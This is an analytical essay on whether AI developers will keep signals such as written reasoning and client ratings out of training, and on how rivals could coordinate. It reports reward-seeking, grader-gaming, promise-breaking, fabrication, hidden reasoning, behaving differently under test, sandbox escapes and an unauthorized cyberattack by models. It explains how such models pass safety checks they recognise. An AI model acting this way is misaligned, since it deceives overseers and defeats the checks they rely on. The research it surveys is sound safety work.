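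Developers also need to know how easily a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any other current model on a benchmark called CoTControl, which did not exist when Google released the model. Clean-looking reasoning is less reassuring when a model could be leaving things out, although this result does not show that Gemini hides anything.

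### What this restraint costs

Developers who leave reasoning unscored may lose some performance, since step-by-step feedback helped OpenAI's model with mathematics. The loss is probably modest, because developers can also improve reasoning by rewarding outcomes.

Readable reasoning is also useful to the developer. Cursor didn't notice that its programming agent was avoiding risky edits until the rate of editing fell sharply. If an agent writes that it is asking a question to avoid a penalty, its developer can find the faulty reward much sooner. Client ratings left out of training offer no comparable benefit, except as an independent test. Developers' decisions not to train on reasoning are therefore only weak evidence that a company would leave out ratings that help it sell merger advice.

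The disadvantage could become much greater if models reason better without words. In "neuralese", a model passes its reasoning from one step to the next as internal numbers that people cannot read. If neuralese made merger advice noticeably better or cheaper, a developer who wanted readable reasoning would have to accept a less competitive product. Refusing to score the written reasoning would not help, because the model would no longer write any.

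### How rewards reach unscored reasoning

Training on the final answer still changes the reasoning that leads to it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that this can favor motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way toward the conclusion that earns more reward. The formula for the ideal trained model shows how. If only the finished analysis receives a score, the probability of a piece of reasoning, r, is proportional to

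π₀(r) × the average of exp(score/β) over the analyses that follow from r.

Suppose a model reasons carefully half the time and dismisses objections the other half. It recommends a deal 50% of the time when it reasons carefully and 90% of the time when it dismisses objections. If clients rate a favorable recommendation one point higher and β is 0.2, training raises the share of reasoning that dismisses objections from 50% to about 64%. This happens even though nobody scored the reasoning, which may contain no sign of dishonesty for a monitor to find.

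A model's reasoning can also be incomplete when it isn't scored. In tests designed to reveal attention to the grader, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of attempts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's study of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

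### Choosing and repairing models

A developer can keep a check out of the reward and still use it to decide which training run to continue. Suppose half of a developer's runs produce honest merger models, 40% produce models with fabrications the check detects, and 10% produce models with fabrications it misses. Discarding every model that fails the check raises the chance of an honest model from 50% to 83%. The other 17% have undetected fabrications, so there are still five honest models for every one the check wrongly passes, the same ratio as before.

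If the developer instead changes the training data and tries to repair each failed model, the result depends on what the repair teaches.

| What the developer does with failed models | Honest models | Models with undetected fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Discards them | 83% | 17% |
| Repairs them, with 7 becoming honest for each 1 whose fabrications become undetectable | 85% | 15% |
| Repairs them, with 5 becoming honest for every 3 whose fabrications become undetectable | 75% | 25% |

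In this example, repair is better than starting again only if it makes more than five models honest for each one it makes undetectable. The developer cannot learn this ratio from the check because both kinds of model pass it.

Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a model's misbehavior might only teach it what graders reward in that situation, leaving its broader tendencies unchanged. They cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Baum similarly argues that a model that can distinguish alignment training from ordinary tasks could learn to respect safety rules only during that training. Baum's example is an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack despite safety instructions it appeared to understand.

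A developer who finds fabricated revenue figures in a model's output still has to repair the model. The developer can hold back a second check and run it only on the final model, so that no earlier decision depends on the result. But if that model fails and the developer repairs it again, the second check has also begun to influence training.

### Models that learned to follow the grader

Training on unrelated tasks can also make a check less reliable. Suppose a merger model learns to build spreadsheets by working out what an automatic grader rewards. If this becomes a general habit, the model may also work out what a safety reviewer wants and provide it whenever it expects a review. It could then pass a check that was never used in its training.

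Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers separated the two tendencies by changing the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one behavior and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

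The opposing preferences were important. When early experiments described only one authority's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it. The main measure compares how often the two copies show a particular behavior. If the rates are p₁ when the grader prefers the behavior and p₂ when the other authority does, the gap is

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The researchers measured the gap in four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They first tested harmless programming choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints generally followed the grader more, whether it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between pairs of authorities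 that did not include the grader changed comparatively little.

The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but smaller and mixed on the other two. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the change.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. In every case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

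| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest, even though it also learned that the company's leadership wanted the task completed. A developer who tested the model while it expected a grader to reward honesty could therefore get a very misleading result. The researchers found the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

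Before testing o3, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please a particular authority and checked whether their method could identify that authority. It usually could, but on three of the four tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers think this happened because the original model already leaned toward the grader and the additional training had not fully changed that.

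They also compared ordinary models with copies that others had trained to reward hack. On one programming choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3 and found no such effect from training with outcome rewards. Olmo probably had much less of this training than o3, so both results could be right. Still, the difference makes it risky to assume that every model becomes a reward-seeker.

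Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards are the main cause, because following the grader works under almost any reward. This is a problem for defenders of separation, who see checkable tasks as a way to improve models without fine-grained grading. A developer could refuse to train on any banker's rankings and still produce a model that treats the safety check as another grader to satisfy.

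### Varied training and the traits that spread

Developers train on many kinds of tasks to make their models broadly useful. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for how such training makes some traits more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

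If a model makes 10,000 attempts in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward in all of them. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, the trick can earn reward in only 100 attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000.

Doing the work properly succeeds across environments, as reward-seeking does, so varied training should strengthen both habits. A developer cannot tell from variety alone which will grow faster. A skilled reward-seeker can score as high as an honest model wherever the grader is right, and higher where the grader makes a mistake.

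Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, describe OpenAI research in which training for good traits such as truthfulness also improved results on several other alignment tests. They reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve. A developer might use this kind of training to counteract reward-seeking, but higher test scores would not prove it had worked, because a reward-seeking model could also achieve them.

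### How each side can use the record

Those who argue for keeping some signals out of training can cite Google, a leading developer that keeps a useful signal out of its rewards while competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. This policy is evidence against the claim that developers will train on every signal they can find. The signal also became less informative once it accidentally affected Google's reward, which supports the argument for leaving it out.

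Those who emphasize competitive pressure can reply that Google gave up little by leaving reasoning unscored, and that companies have been less restrained with signals that attract users. The o3 results also support their premise that training for capability affects the model a safety check examines. But this effect seems to come largely from outcome rewards, which can be accurate, so it would remain even if every company stopped training on unreliable judgments such as bankers' rankings.

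Readable reasoning has commercial value because it helps developers find faulty rewards, which gives the market view some support. Reward-seeking weakens another part of that view. When a bank tests a merger-analysis model before buying it, the bank is also grading it, and a model that recognizes the test may disclose every pension debt then but leave some out of its later work. The bank would learn more by checking a sample of the model's ordinary work after the purchase, provided the model cannot tell which analyses the bank will check.

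## Whether rivals can hold back together

Google loses little by not scoring written reasoning. A developer that stopped training on client ratings or bankers' rankings could lose much more. Few would stop alone, but a developer might if its rivals did the same.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

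Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing to a rival. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

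s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

If every team's capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends instead on its lead over the second team, and a leader that is only slightly ahead can take few precautions without losing its lead. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity e | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
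| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger when neither knows anything about the other's capabilities, but not when both do. AI developers are closer to the second case, because independent testers publish rankings of their models.

A larger µ means capability matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners. Under full enmity, two uninformed teams both choose complete safety once µ reaches 2, but six such teams do so only once it reaches 6. The model therefore predicts little pressure to use a signal if leaving it out slows a developer only slightly compared with the usual differences between companies.

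The model describes a contest with one winner, unlike the market for merger models. It also assumes that every gain in speed from cutting safety adds to the risk, but training on an accurate signal could improve a merger model without making it more dangerous.

### When holding back pays

Developers' interests may conflict less than the word "race" implies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that favor cooperation: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

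Suppose two companies sell merger models, and each decides whether to train on client ratings. The table shows one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | Rival leaves ratings out | Rival trains on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaves ratings out | 10 | 4 |
| Company trains on ratings | 12 | 6 |

Each company earns more by training on the ratings, whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither did. Now suppose clients find out who uses the ratings and some of them switch to the more candid product, so that a company that uses them alone earns 9 instead of 12. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is the better choice when

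10p + 4(1 − p) > 9p + 6(1 − p),

or when p is above two thirds. If a company that held back alone earned 5 instead of 4, p would only have to exceed one half.

The first change lowers the advantage a company gains by not holding back when its rivals do, and the second lowers the exposure of a company that holds back alone. Trust is represented by p. Shared upside is the benefit when all the companies hold back, and shared downside is the harm when none of them do.

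Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as an exaggerated view of how much developers' interests conflict, and making sure each developer knows that the others understand the benefits of cooperation. This helps companies in the second situation, where they may hold back if they trust each other. In the first situation, a company will still train on the ratings even if it understands its position perfectly.

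Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies on a different mechanism, a "race to the top" in which "market-like forces" spread one company's responsible practices to others. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A refusal to train on user ratings could spread this way if enough researchers cared about it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence, and he considers the company's standards far too low.

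### What the pauses and delays restricted

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Two of the leading companies nevertheless slowed some of their work within months.

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for tighter safeguards: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach its critical threshold for hacking ability. The company planned to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' reasoning and do more alignment research.

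The September pause followed another escape. An agent training on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it decided to stop that run and then pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI would resume once it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on October 1.

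*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, adds that the reward already penalized this kind of escape and that OpenAI would start a new run with more alignment measures. The pause therefore improved OpenAI's security and limited when it trained. It did not rule out any training signal, and the new run may use more signals. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers kept running, so customers lost nothing immediately.

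OpenAI may have found it easier to slow down at that time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. At a staff meeting, chief executive Sam Altman had also discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival labs, though agreement looked difficult.

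OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier, which would be a more lasting change. The documentation could list every reward and what each grader is allowed to read. This would make a forbidden signal easier to find, but only after someone had decided to forbid it.

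Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models to work such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

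Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure for the effect on safety. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research continues, though the forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible because a company can lose ground to its rivals for six weeks without giving the world six more weeks to prepare.

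Another of Anthropic's measures came closer to limiting training signals. After its models reached real servers during security tests, the company froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments, 北京商报 reports. A freeze can keep out new rewards for a while, but existing rewards continue to shape the model.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If that research includes grading a successor's outputs, the company won't be able to use its best model as a grader during the wait, but it can still use an older one. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei's proposed legal requirement of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

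### Promises, a lawsuit and the law

On September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

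OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The standards matter more for training signals than the auditors do, because if they don't specify which signals a company may use, an auditor could approve a developer that trains on every client rating it collects.

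Companies that agree to hold back together risk a lawsuit. On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case rests largely on the events of September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

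The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to private agreements among companies to hold back, which they say reduce the value of their subscriptions. Someone could make the same complaint about a pact to stop training on thumbs-up ratings, if users preferred models trained on them.

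Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said companies could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The lawsuit shows that coordination carries a legal risk, but its allegations do not establish that such agreements are illegal.

Existing laws mostly regulate what a finished product does. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems that distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if this effect was not the system's objective. It could therefore cover a chatbot that learned from user ratings to encourage a gambler. But a company may still train on the ratings if the resulting product stays within the law.

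California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children to take breaks. An operator can comply and still train its chatbot to prolong conversations. Draft Chinese rules for humanlike chatbots, from December 2025, would require providers to get separate consent from users before training on their interaction data. This would directly limit a training signal, but only to protect privacy, and companies could still use data from users who consented.

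In September 2026, *THE Journal* reported on a draft code of conduct that Microsoft had written for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. Models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft could teach these priorities using almost any training signal. At the time, the company had not yet used the draft in training.

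### A rule about one signal

None of these measures is a shared ban on a useful signal. Developers could agree to such a ban, such as keeping thumbs-up ratings out of every reward, which would be much narrower than a slowdown. A company that obeyed would lose one source of improvement but could keep training at full speed. In the terms of Askell and colleagues, the narrower agreement lowers both the exposure of a company that complies and the advantage of one that cheats.

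A narrow rule also gives companies less to argue about, because it is easier to determine whether a grader reads user ratings than whether a company is developing AI too fast. Such a rule may meet less political resistance too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump saying that the United States will not be "putting on brakes", an objection that has little force against a rule about ratings. If the government imposed the rule, companies would not need a private agreement.

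It is hard to check that everyone complies. Outsiders can see some evidence of a general slowdown, because large training runs need a lot of computing power and companies announce their releases. But a finished model contains no record of which signals trained it. If it flatters users, the cause might be thumbs-up ratings or paid raters who like flattery.

A company could also follow the wording of the rule and still get the signal. It could ask an AI judge which answer users would prefer, train on a rival's outputs that already reflect user ratings, or use the ratings to decide which changes to keep, as in A/B testing. A rule that covered only the reward would leave these easy substitutes, but extending it to all of them would make it much less simple.

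Inspectors inside the companies could catch some of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes giving outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, so they can assess training pipelines as well as finished models. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and Anthropic has committed to it without waiting for other companies.

Suppose a company does 1,000 training runs a year and uses a forbidden signal in ten of them. An inspector who examines 50 runs at random has about a 40% chance of finding at least one violation, assuming the signal is recognizable. The inspector would probably do better to start from a released model and trace the runs, datasets and reward models behind it. The company could also store user ratings where training systems cannot read them and let the inspector check the access records.

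Even a 40% chance of being caught may be enough to deter cheating. If a company loses $100 million when an inspector finds a violation, the expected penalty is $40 million. That gives it good reason to forgo a $5 million gain from training on client ratings, but not a $50 million gain from training on bankers' rankings. Weak inspection can therefore be enough to enforce a ban on a signal of modest value, but a ban on a very valuable one needs better inspection or larger penalties.

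The rule would also have to cover companies outside the agreement. Lifland argues that a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small probably requires international coordination, because the American lead over China is too short. Banning one training signal would reduce that lead less than a slowdown would, so American companies might accept a ban even if China didn't. But a bank could still download an open Chinese model and train it on its own clients' ratings, which inspections at American labs would not detect.
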